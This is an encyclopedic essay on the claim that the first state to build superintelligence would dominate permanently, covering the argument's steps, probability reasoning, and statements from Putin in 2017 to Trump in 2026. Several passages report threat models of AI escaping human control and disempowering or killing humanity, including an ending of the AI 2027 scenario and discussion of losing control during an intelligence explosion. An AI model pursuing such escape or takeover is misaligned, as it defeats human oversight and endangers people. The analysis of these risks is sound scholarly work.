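# Claims that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate permanently

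## What the claim says and the steps it depends on

Proponents of this claim expect AI to become so capable that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every other country, including those with nuclear weapons, and stay dominant permanently. Politicians, strategists and heads of AI companies have made versions of the claim since 2017, usually with the United States and China in mind.

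Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above the level of human experts. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence was only a theoretical possibility when Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026. The argument about dominance depends little on the exact definitions, because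 states could just as well race towards any AI strong enough to let its owner take control of the other states.

The claim depends partly on how quickly superintelligence might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI that does AI research could produce better AI, which would then do the research faster, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. If the loop keeps accelerating progress, the result is an intelligence explosion. A slow transition to superintelligence would give other states time to adapt, but a fast one might not.

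### Decisive strategic advantage

The central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom says an actor has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

This defines a capacity, so a state that could take over the world but chooses not to still has the advantage. The capacity also depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination can be much harder to achieve than destruction. A country with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin its rivals, but it can't make them obey on every matter, and they may be able to ruin it in return.

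Bostrom's wording does not specify how long the advantage lasts, but other writers have included duration. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and "sustain that position indefinitely". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a narrower definition, a decisive military advantage. Two people can therefore agree that superintelligence would bring a "decisive" advantage but disagree about whether that advantage would last through the decade.

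### Important, decisive and permanent

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three claims of very different strength as one: that AI matters greatly for national power, that a lead in AI would be decisive, and that the resulting position would be permanent.

Someone can accept that AI matters greatly and reject the rest of the claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that a country might gain a good deal from better AI, including against its competitors, without being able to dominate them, and that those competitors might catch up in time. They add that the idea of a race then makes much less sense, since a race has a finishing line and nobody speaks, for example, of a race to a higher GDP.

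A lead is decisive only if the leader can impose its will, and being much stronger is not always enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which a far more powerful country failed to get the political result it wanted. A more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people with stone-age tools have resisted most attempts at contact, often violently. These cases are limited as evidence. Outside powers have had almost nothing to gain on North Sentinel, as Mateusz concedes, and a government indifferent to killing the islanders could overrun the island whenever it liked. Mateusz asks whether a state could impose its values at a moral cost it would accept, which is a harder test than Bostrom's. The examples do show that a technological gap, however wide, doesn't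 automatically produce obedience.

Permanence is a further claim. Patell and Guest observe that governments might expect even a decisive American advantage to be temporary, because they could eventually catch up in AI or find strategic strength elsewhere. Bostrom's term for the permanent case is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. The definition covers internal threats as well as external ones, so a regime that had subdued every foreign rival but could still fall to a coup would not qualify. Writers on AI also use the term "lock-in" for a condition in which nobody can displace one actor's power or values any longer.

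Evidence for the modest claim gives little support to the stronger ones. If AI let a country design weapons twice as fast, that would show that AI matters to military power. It would not show whether a rival's missile submarines would survive an attack, or whether the rival would have the same design tools two years later.

### Weaker and stronger versions

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority that AI might provide. Both fall between a useful lead and permanent rule. Subnuclear dominance would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. It might come, for example, from a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, or new generations of drones. A strategic monopoly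 would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave the fate of rivals in one state's hands. That would take something like sensors that reveal submarines under water, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike.

Sytsma (2026) sets out an economic version of the claim in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead faster than a follower can close it. Better AI is used more widely, which brings in money and experience, and both go into still better AI and more hardware, until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance on any timescale that matters. Sytsma contrasts this with a first-mover advantage, which is an initial lead that runs out. The term describes resources, not intentions. The losing country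 could be poor by comparison and still have its nuclear weapons, so a decisive economic advantage isn't yet world domination, though it might pay for the means to achieve it.

### The steps of the argument

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the whole view the dominance doctrine. As they describe it, a self-reinforcing lead in AI research gives a state new weapons, which let it neutralise its opponents and establish an unassailable world order. The argument can be broken down further into six steps.

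1. A lead exists. One state reaches a given level of AI before any other. A lead in time is the number of months or years before the next state gets there; a lead in capability is how much better the leader's systems are on a given day. When progress is fast, a short lead in time can be a large lead in capability.
2. The lead widens. Proponents expect this to happen once AI systems do most AI research, because the state with the better systems then also improves them faster. The size of the gap matters because no single advance may be enough to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of capability and suggest that a state might need to stand at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15.
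3. The lead becomes usable military or economic superiority. Better AI has to turn into weapons, production and plans that work outside the data centre, in quantities that count.
4. The superiority overcomes nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers maintain a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Patell and Guest give the condition for getting past it: the leader must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation until that harm is no longer unacceptably disastrous.
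5. The leader prevents later catch-up. AI capabilities spread to rivals and users through imitation, trade, publication and theft, a process called diffusion. The leader has to stop this or make it harmless. On the account that Amadori and colleagues describe, it would do so by shutting down every other AI programme, through threats or by force.
6. The state controls the AI throughout. This requires alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or principals intend.

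The last step, keeping the AI under human control, has to hold from the beginning. If humans lose control of the leading AI, no state has an advantage to make permanent, however far ahead that AI is. Amadori and colleagues treat this assumption as what divides people who expect dominance from those who expect superintelligence to escape control and wipe out or disempower humanity; the two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. Some analyses simply assume control. Sytsma does so openly and presents the economic results as conditional on it. Whether control holds may matter little to the countries left behind, since Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger them either way.

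The weaker versions need fewer of these steps. Subnuclear dominance leaves nuclear deterrence in place. A decisive economic advantage doesn't require disarming anyone, and in Sytsma's analysis it doesn't require an intelligence explosion either, since returns from wide use and reinvestment can be enough to widen the gap. A strategic monopoly has to overcome nuclear deterrence, but it could in principle collapse after ten years. Permanent world domination by a state requires every step, or another way to achieve what any skipped step would have achieved.

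### How the steps combine

An argument with many steps can be weaker than any one of them. Suppose that one state already has a lead, so that five steps remain, and suppose that each has a 70 per cent chance of holding. These numbers are invented. If the steps are independent of one another, the chance that all five hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 per cent. Someone who finds each step fairly likely should, on these assumptions, think the conclusion fairly unlikely. At 90 per cent a step the total is 59 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 3.

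The arithmetic is right, but the assumption of independence is doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, warns against this kind of calculation in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent overall. By the time Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. Each success was evidence that Silver had misjudged the race, and so a reason to raise the odds of the next. A forecaster has to estimate the chance of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and people find it hard to revise their expectations far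 enough when the earlier successes are only hypothetical.

The steps towards dominance share a common cause, the strength of recursive self-improvement. For example, there might be two equally likely worlds, one where an intelligence explosion is rapid and each of the five remaining steps has a 90 per cent chance, and one where progress is gradual and each has a 50 per cent chance. Each step still has a 70 per cent chance on average. But the chance that all five hold is about 31 per cent, nearly double the 17 per cent it would be if the steps were independent, because success at one step makes it more likely that this is the fast world.

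Correlation between the steps doesn't necessarily make dominance more likely, because the fast progress that gives a state an enormous lead might also cause it to lose control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make losing control more likely, since people would have less time to be careful. If the chance of keeping control is 50 per cent in the fast world and 90 per cent in the gradual one, with the other four steps as before, the total drops back to about 19 per cent.

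Multiplying the steps also leaves out alternative routes to dominance. A state might defeat or disarm its rivals, or it might outgrow them so far that they had to accept its terms, and only one of these routes needs to work. In the first calculation, the military route, superiority followed by victory over nuclear deterrence, has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If the economic route has an independent chance of 40 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 69 per cent. With the other three steps at 70 per cent each, the total rises from 17 per cent to 24 per cent. Treating the economic route as a full substitute overstates its chance of success, because a country that has fallen far behind in income can still threaten nuclear retaliation if the leader tries to dictate to it.

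It is also hard to decide what counts as one step. Yudkowsky points out that people tend to avoid very high and very low probabilities, so a sceptic can push almost any overall probability towards zero by listing more stages. He had criticised Jeff Kaufman's many-staged estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his estimates were already conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route was far likelier than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy.

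Nuclear deterrence shows how much the estimate can depend on how the steps are divided. A forecaster who treats deterrence as one obstacle might put the chance of overcoming it at 70 per cent. If the forecaster instead splits it into finding the submarines, finding the mobile launchers and stopping any remaining missiles, and gives each step 70 per cent, multiplying them gives 34 per cent. There is some reason to split it, since Patell and Guest think a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear powers would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at the same time. But AI that could find submarines would probably be good at finding launchers too, and a missile defence that stopped every missile would make finding either of them unnecessary.

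## Who has made the claim, from Putin's 2017 remark to 2026

The most quoted version of the claim comes from Vladimir Putin, the Russian president. Speaking to students about artificial intelligence on 1 September 2017, he said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) took this wording from RT, Russia's state-funded broadcaster. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin*, which draws on the Associated Press, has "will be the ruler of the world" instead.

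Putin made the remark on 1 September 2017, the day Russian schools reopened, while giving a televised "open lesson" about the country's future in the city of Yaroslavl, northeast of Moscow. Gant News reported that more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. The lesson also included videos about nuclear-powered icebreakers and a space launch centre. Putin's opening remarks, reproduced in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), are largely advice about choosing a profession. He told the students that competition between countries was fierce, that some countries had larger populations and better technology than Russia, and that Russia needed new kinds of advance to keep its sovereignty. He didn't mention AI until later. In that setting, the famous sentence sounds more like encouragement to study AI than a worked-out forecast.

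People who quote Putin's 2017 remark usually leave out what he said next. He added that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", and that if Russia became the leader it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it already did with nuclear technology. Some news outlets reported that Russia meant to take over the world with AI. Meyer points out that this is not quite what Putin said. The promise to share was easy to make, and the nuclear technology that Russia exports is for power stations, not warheads. Still, a leader that did share the technology would help others catch up.

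Putin did not say how big a lead it would take, how long the ruler would rule, or how AI would bring this about. He came closest to describing a mechanism when he predicted, as Fox Business also reports, that drones would fight future wars and that a side that had lost all its drones would have to surrender. He was talking about AI in general and did not mention AGI or superintelligence. The remark shows little more than that a head of state found the idea worth repeating to schoolchildren.

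### Early writing on military AI

Security researchers were more cautious. In a 2017 study for Harvard's Belfer Center, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote that AI could be as important to national security as nuclear weapons, aircraft and computers. None of those technologies has given one country lasting rule over the others.

*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), opens with Putin's sentence but addresses a narrower question, which is how narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one kind of task, would affect military power over the next two decades. Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which are useful in almost everything, rather than to a particular weapon. Its effect on military power therefore depends heavily on how fast it spreads. Companies have commercial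 reasons to copy one another's AI, some of them publish their methods, and a finished algorithm needs far less computing power to run than to train. If military AI closely resembles civilian AI, a country that gets ahead will struggle to keep its lead.

He also argues that inventing a technology is often less important than working out how to use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. In 1940 the French, British and Germans all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had found a better way to combine them, and they won.

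Horowitz also takes seriously the possibility that military AI will be hard for rivals to acquire. Some of its most important uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, may have no civilian equivalent for rivals to copy. Computing might also cost too much for all but the richest countries and companies. Being first would then bring substantial advantages, but Horowitz expects these to shift power among countries such as the United States, China and Russia, without necessarily producing a single winner.

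He says AGI is beyond the article's scope and gives it one paragraph. He accepts that the first country to develop it might lock in its economic or military leadership, but thinks it unlikely that any country would get far enough ahead to do so before others caught up. Little of his argument for this is specific to AGI. His historical cases are technologies that people invented and other people copied, and none of them could do research on its own successor. He was also writing when AGI looked remote. He cites surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. So he and later writers disagree partly about what kind of technology AI would become.

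### A lead of years, or of months

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct version of the military claim in June 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that countries that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't."

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, working on new technology day and night. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Robots would also automate physical labour, so the leading country would have more weapons as well as better ones. He imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks economic growth could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year, which within a decade would make the leader's economy far larger than those of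 the countries behind it.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, which he attributes to military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If a century of progress took only a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the normal speed.

Aschenbrenner also says that "mere months" might be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, but the same calculation supports this claim much less well. At ten times the normal speed, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies regularly fight with equipment much older than that. A lead that short would therefore have to be decisive for another reason. Aschenbrenner suggests that within those months the leader's AI might go from roughly human level to well beyond it, and that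 the first superintelligences might win before they were widely used. They might shut down the other side's armed forces by hacking, direct small drone swarms against its leaders and their families, or design biological weapons. This version of the argument depends less on factories, but it assumes much more about what intelligence can do without them.

He believes the advantage would probably include the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction might slow things down, but answers that a decisive advantage wouldn't require godlike inventions. This addresses the limits of science better than it addresses friction, because even an unremarkable new missile has to go through testing, production and training before it is useful in a war.

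The essay is most explicit about how long dominance would last when it discusses dictators. Coups and popular revolts have threatened past dictatorships, and Aschenbrenner argues that a robot army and police force programmed to obey one person could remove both dangers. Mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection would find any remaining dissent. He hopes that the United States and its allies would instead use their lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, much as they did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But robots that obey one person would be just as useful to an elected leader who wanted to stay in office, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it.

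He wants the lead to be long enough for the leader to slow down at a critical moment, perhaps for six months, to make sure that its AI is safe. With a lead of only two months, he writes, there would be no margin for safety. A lead of a few months might therefore be enough to dominate the world but too short to check that the leader's AI would obey. He also doesn't take an American lead for granted, and warns that China could build more power stations, make good enough chips and steal the rest from poorly guarded American laboratories.

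### Dominance as a danger

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They see similar stakes but are much more pessimistic about trying to get there first. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and suggest that a country with sole possession of it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The comparison is imperfect, since Cortés also had many thousands of indigenous allies and was helped by a smallpox epidemic.

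In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang ask the reader to imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, with 10,000 copies running at once. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, which is their cautious case, a decade of AI development would take a year. If this intelligence explosion produced superintelligence, the result could be a strategic monopoly, even over nuclear powers. They don't specify how many months or years ahead a country would have to be. Even without an intelligence explosion, they write, the first mover's advantage might last "for years—or indefinitely". They also think that AI surveillance might keep a totalitarian regime in power permanently.

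But Hendrycks and colleagues think that running AI research this way at full speed with today's safeguards would likely end in a loss of control, leaving the AIs dominant instead of any state. They also infer that rivals would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In their view, dominance may well be possible, but a state that seeks it will probably be sabotaged or lose control of its own AI.

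*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes an American company automating its AI research while China tries to keep up. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes a passage in which American defence officials wonder whether, in cyberwarfare, "a six-month AI lead is enough to render an opponent blind and defenseless". They also worry that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Their concern about what such a lead could do helps persuade them that stopping would be too risky.

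The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and AIs that nobody controls kill nearly all of humanity. In the other, the American side slows down long enough to build AI it can trust, and the world becomes prosperous under a federal government that is called the United Nations but is obviously American-led. A state ends up dominant only in the second ending. A scenario is useful for checking whether a sequence of events is coherent, but the six-month figure in this one rests only on the authors' judgement.

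### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made a version of the claim in which a group of countries leads. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies. According to a critical article in Current Affairs, the entente would try to develop powerful AI before the autocracies and so keep them in check. It would have military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. Amodei wanted a clear advantage but allowed that it might be temporary. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* goes further and describes the essay as a vision in which AI compresses a century of scientific progress into about a decade and perhaps secures the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

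He was more explicit about how long a lead might last in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek and American export controls. If China could not get millions of advanced chips, he wrote, the world might become unipolar for a time, because only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but that these countries might turn a temporary lead into a durable one because AI can help build better AI.

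Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a future AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the response time of the physical world might limit them. This AI need not be as far beyond humans as superintelligence, so on his account the struggle for power might start earlier than Aschenbrenner's argument requires. The essay also names four tools that autocracies could use for oppression. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists them as fully autonomous weapon swarms, AI surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. Weapon swarms and strategic advice would also be useful against foreign countries. Amodei argues that democracies should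 use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

He also cautions that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood" about the risks he discusses. This makes the essay hard to refute, but citing it as a prediction that dominance will follow would misrepresent it.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, considers Amodei's coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests. He says that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". The Current Affairs critic objects to a picture of the world in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies. Someone could share that objection to the coalition's aims and still think the coalition would win.

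### Whether the texts show what they assert

A more basic objection is that these writers describe dominance in detail without showing that it would happen. Specialists disagree even on the direction of the effect. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. If it mainly spread them, a leading country could be more powerful than ever and still face more enemies able to do it serious harm.

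Jon Lindsay, who teaches security studies at Georgia Tech, is much harsher. He compares the literature on AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world, and thinks much of it is meant to persuade and written by people who don't much care whether it is true. AI companies and defence contractors benefit when governments believe that a rival might win a race for superintelligence. In his view, forecasts such as *AI 2027* look precise but rest on doubtful assumptions. Amodei, for one, does run a company that sells AI. Such commercial interests are a reason to check the arguments more carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false.

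Lindsay also accuses the literature of contradicting itself. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Schmidt and others, which foresees either a loss of control or the "supreme hegemony" of a victor without the usual checks. Lindsay says the book predicts that AI will create both order and chaos, and both ignorance and certainty, and he objects that anything follows from a contradiction. This is the weakest part of his case. The book says that leaders will be unable to trust their intelligence reports and that machines will kill with great precision, and both could easily be true in the same war. Likewise, AI could destabilise the world for ten years and then determine who runs it.

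Lindsay is more persuasive about war. Sensors can gather data, weapons can act on it, and AI can fill in the gaps, but somebody still has to decide what the fighting is for and how much it is worth. He thinks this judgement remains a human job, and that war is a kind of bargaining between people who are willing to kill and die. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, which is very hard to defend now that some researchers think AGI has already arrived. But his point about bargaining doesn't depend on that forecast, because even a perfect general can't decide for the other side when to stop fighting.

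These texts assert more than they show, to different degrees. Aschenbrenner says superintelligence could likely take out a nuclear deterrent, and supports this with a list of technologies that might exist. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar list but call the technologies possibilities. The sceptics do this too, since Horowitz gave AGI one paragraph and Lindsay says he can't do justice to his larger claims about intelligence and war in a short piece.

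Defenders can answer that it is unfair to demand evidence, because no country has ever had superintelligence, so there can't be a precedent. Aschenbrenner comes close to this reply when he expects kinds of weapon that nobody can yet imagine. Hendrycks and colleagues do too when they include "unknown unknowns" among the possible superweapons. They also recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that the next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

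The reply has some force against anyone who rules out dominance because it has never happened. But the lack of a precedent should make people less confident about either outcome, and proponents do cite precedents, such as the Gulf War and the conquistadors, when these help their case. The atomic bomb is also an imperfect parallel. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that before the first test, the Manhattan Project's scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that the risk was below a limit of three in a million. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a war between a country with superintelligence and one without it.

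The main versions differ most in the lead they assume and in how long they expect dominance to last.

| Version | Lead assumed | Kind of dominance | Duration | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2017 | Unstated | "Ruler of the world" | Unstated | Unstated, apart from a prediction about drone wars |
| Horowitz, 2018 | One large enough to consolidate, which he thinks unlikely | Economic or military leadership | Locked in, if the lead were large enough | AGI that rivals can't adopt in time |
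| Situational Awareness, 2024 | One to three years, possibly months | Complete military dominance, even over nuclear powers | Possibly permanent under a dictator | Automated weapons research, robot factories, hacking |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Sole possession, with no figure in months or years | Subnuclear dominance or strategic monopoly | Years, or indefinitely | AI research by AI, leading to superweapons |
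| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Six months, as a question officials ask | A "blind and defenseless" opponent | Depends on the ending | Automated AI research and cyberwarfare |
| Amodei, 2024 to January 2026 | Unspecified, from better access to chips | Military superiority for a coalition of democracies | Temporary, possibly durable | Faster science and AI that improves AI |

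## The language of dominance in official US and Chinese documents

Governments have mostly made weaker claims than Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks and colleagues. Until January 2025 American presidents wanted the country to lead in AI, and since then Donald Trump has wanted it to dominate. But few American documents mention AGI, and the main ones don't predict that the winner of an AI race would dominate permanently. Chinese leaders write more about catching up and using AI. The boldest official proposal came from a commission that advises the US Congress, and a private group went further in a memo to the president.

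### American documents before 2025

Trump signed the first American executive order devoted to AI, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 11 February 2019. In it he called continued leadership "of paramount importance to maintaining the economic and national security of the United States". Its modest measures covered research priorities, access to government data, technical standards and training for workers. He did not mention AGI or say what would happen to a country that came second.

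The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired, was more alarmed. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade, and they titled half of the report "Winning the Technology Competition". But they also wrote that the race for AI supremacy was not like the race to the moon, because AI is not a single breakthrough. On that view, a country wins by staying ahead in many fields at once, and it can start to lose again the following year. The commissioners' argument did not depend on AGI, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote four years later, discusses sole possession of superintelligence.

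In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Joe Biden said that the United States must "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". He told agencies to protect AI companies from espionage, test the most capable models and adopt AI faster in defence and intelligence work. He referred to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day, not to AGI. He warned that the country could lose ground to its competitors, so he evidently did not think its lead was permanent.

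A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security effects of trade with China, went much further. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It also called for multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and for the Pentagon to give AI suppliers its highest priority rating, which would put their orders ahead of others when goods are scarce.

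The recommendation made AGI a national goal but did not explain how AGI would let the United States dominate anyone or for how long. The historical comparison doesn't suggest lasting dominance either, since the original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly of about four years, from the first American atomic test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. The journalist Garrison Lovely also objected at the time that the commission had presented no real evidence of a comparable Chinese government programme.

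The longest period of dominance appears in an unofficial text, a January 2025 memo to the president titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. It came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Schmidt founded to carry on the earlier AI commission's work. According to the memo, the United States could "secure dominance for the next century" if it funded several large AGI programmes, built an AGI computing cluster on a military base and prepared to attack and defend AGI systems.

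The rest of the memo does little to support that figure. It puts the United States ahead in chips and top-tier data centres, and China ahead in energy, where it generated about twice as much electricity in 2022. The memo also describes AGI as the next general-purpose technology, after the machine age, electrification and digitisation. The United States led those transformations, as the memo says, and China still became its competitor. The memo also predicted the "next level of AGI" within the year, so it treats AGI more as a series of improving systems than as a single decisive invention.

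### From leadership to dominance

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order still had "American Leadership" in its title, and it did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Later that year, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) again described its purpose as enhancing "America's global AI dominance".

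The word "sustain" implies that the United States already had "global AI dominance" in January 2025. The phrase must therefore mean something closer to being well ahead in the AI industry than to having power over other countries, since the United States did not control China.

*Winning the Race* (2025), the AI Action Plan that the White House released in July, opens with a quotation in which Trump uses stronger words. He says that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". "Maintain" and "unchallenged" come closer to permanence than anything in the earlier orders, although Trump is stating a goal and not making a forecast.

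Trump's advisers justify the race in their introduction to the plan by arguing that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. This ecosystem consists of the American chips, models and software that other countries use, and the advisers want to export all of it to allies. This resembles the way American companies came to dominate operating systems or internet search. The advisers' case for winning doesn't rest on AGI or superintelligence, or on overcoming anyone's nuclear deterrent.

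Trump also used the word "dominance" in later orders. In November 2025, when he launched a programme to use AI in scientific research, he wrote of "a race for global technology dominance" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). In a June 2026 order on cybersecurity, he referred to "our global AI dominance" as something the country already had (Federal Register, 2026).

A December 2025 executive order comes closest to presenting dominance as a result of leadership in AI. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that American leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". But the order was about domestic law, and competition with China served as an argument for overriding state rules such as California's. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial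 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's aim was to protect American AI companies from complying with inconsistent state rules.

Other American politicians used more colourful language. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that AI could create superpowers and that America was the "superhero" and China the "supervillain". *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) also quotes Senator Jim Banks, who called the race a moral one, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. These remarks express fear of coming second, but none of the three explained what the winner would be able to do.

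### "Whoever wins Superintelligence wins"

Trump came closest to Putin's 2017 remark in September 2026. On 14 September, the headline of Bolt's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) quoted him as saying, "Whoever Wins AI, Wins". He also posted a series of messages that day calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he insisted that the country must not lose the race with China and that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and clever president.

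He repeated the slogan to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, adding the word "Superintelligence": "whoever wins Superintelligence wins. That's the group that wins." He said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. Innocent (2026) reports these words under the headline *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, though the president had not said this. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, describes the aim as becoming the "undisputed global leader", which differs from both the slogan and Innocent's headline. Taken literally, "whoever wins, wins" is a tautology. It leaves listeners to decide what the winner gets, and some journalists took it to mean world domination.

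The new word in the slogan also matters less than it seems to, because it is a new name for AI. In the same speech Trump announced that American government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and he put this into an executive order on 29 September. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order's instruction that the executive branch use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms, and notes that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI.

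That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, so software that recommends films counts as Super Intelligence. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a new legal definition, but the order changed only the name. So when Trump said "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", he was talking about AI in general, as Putin was, and not about machines far more capable than the best humans.

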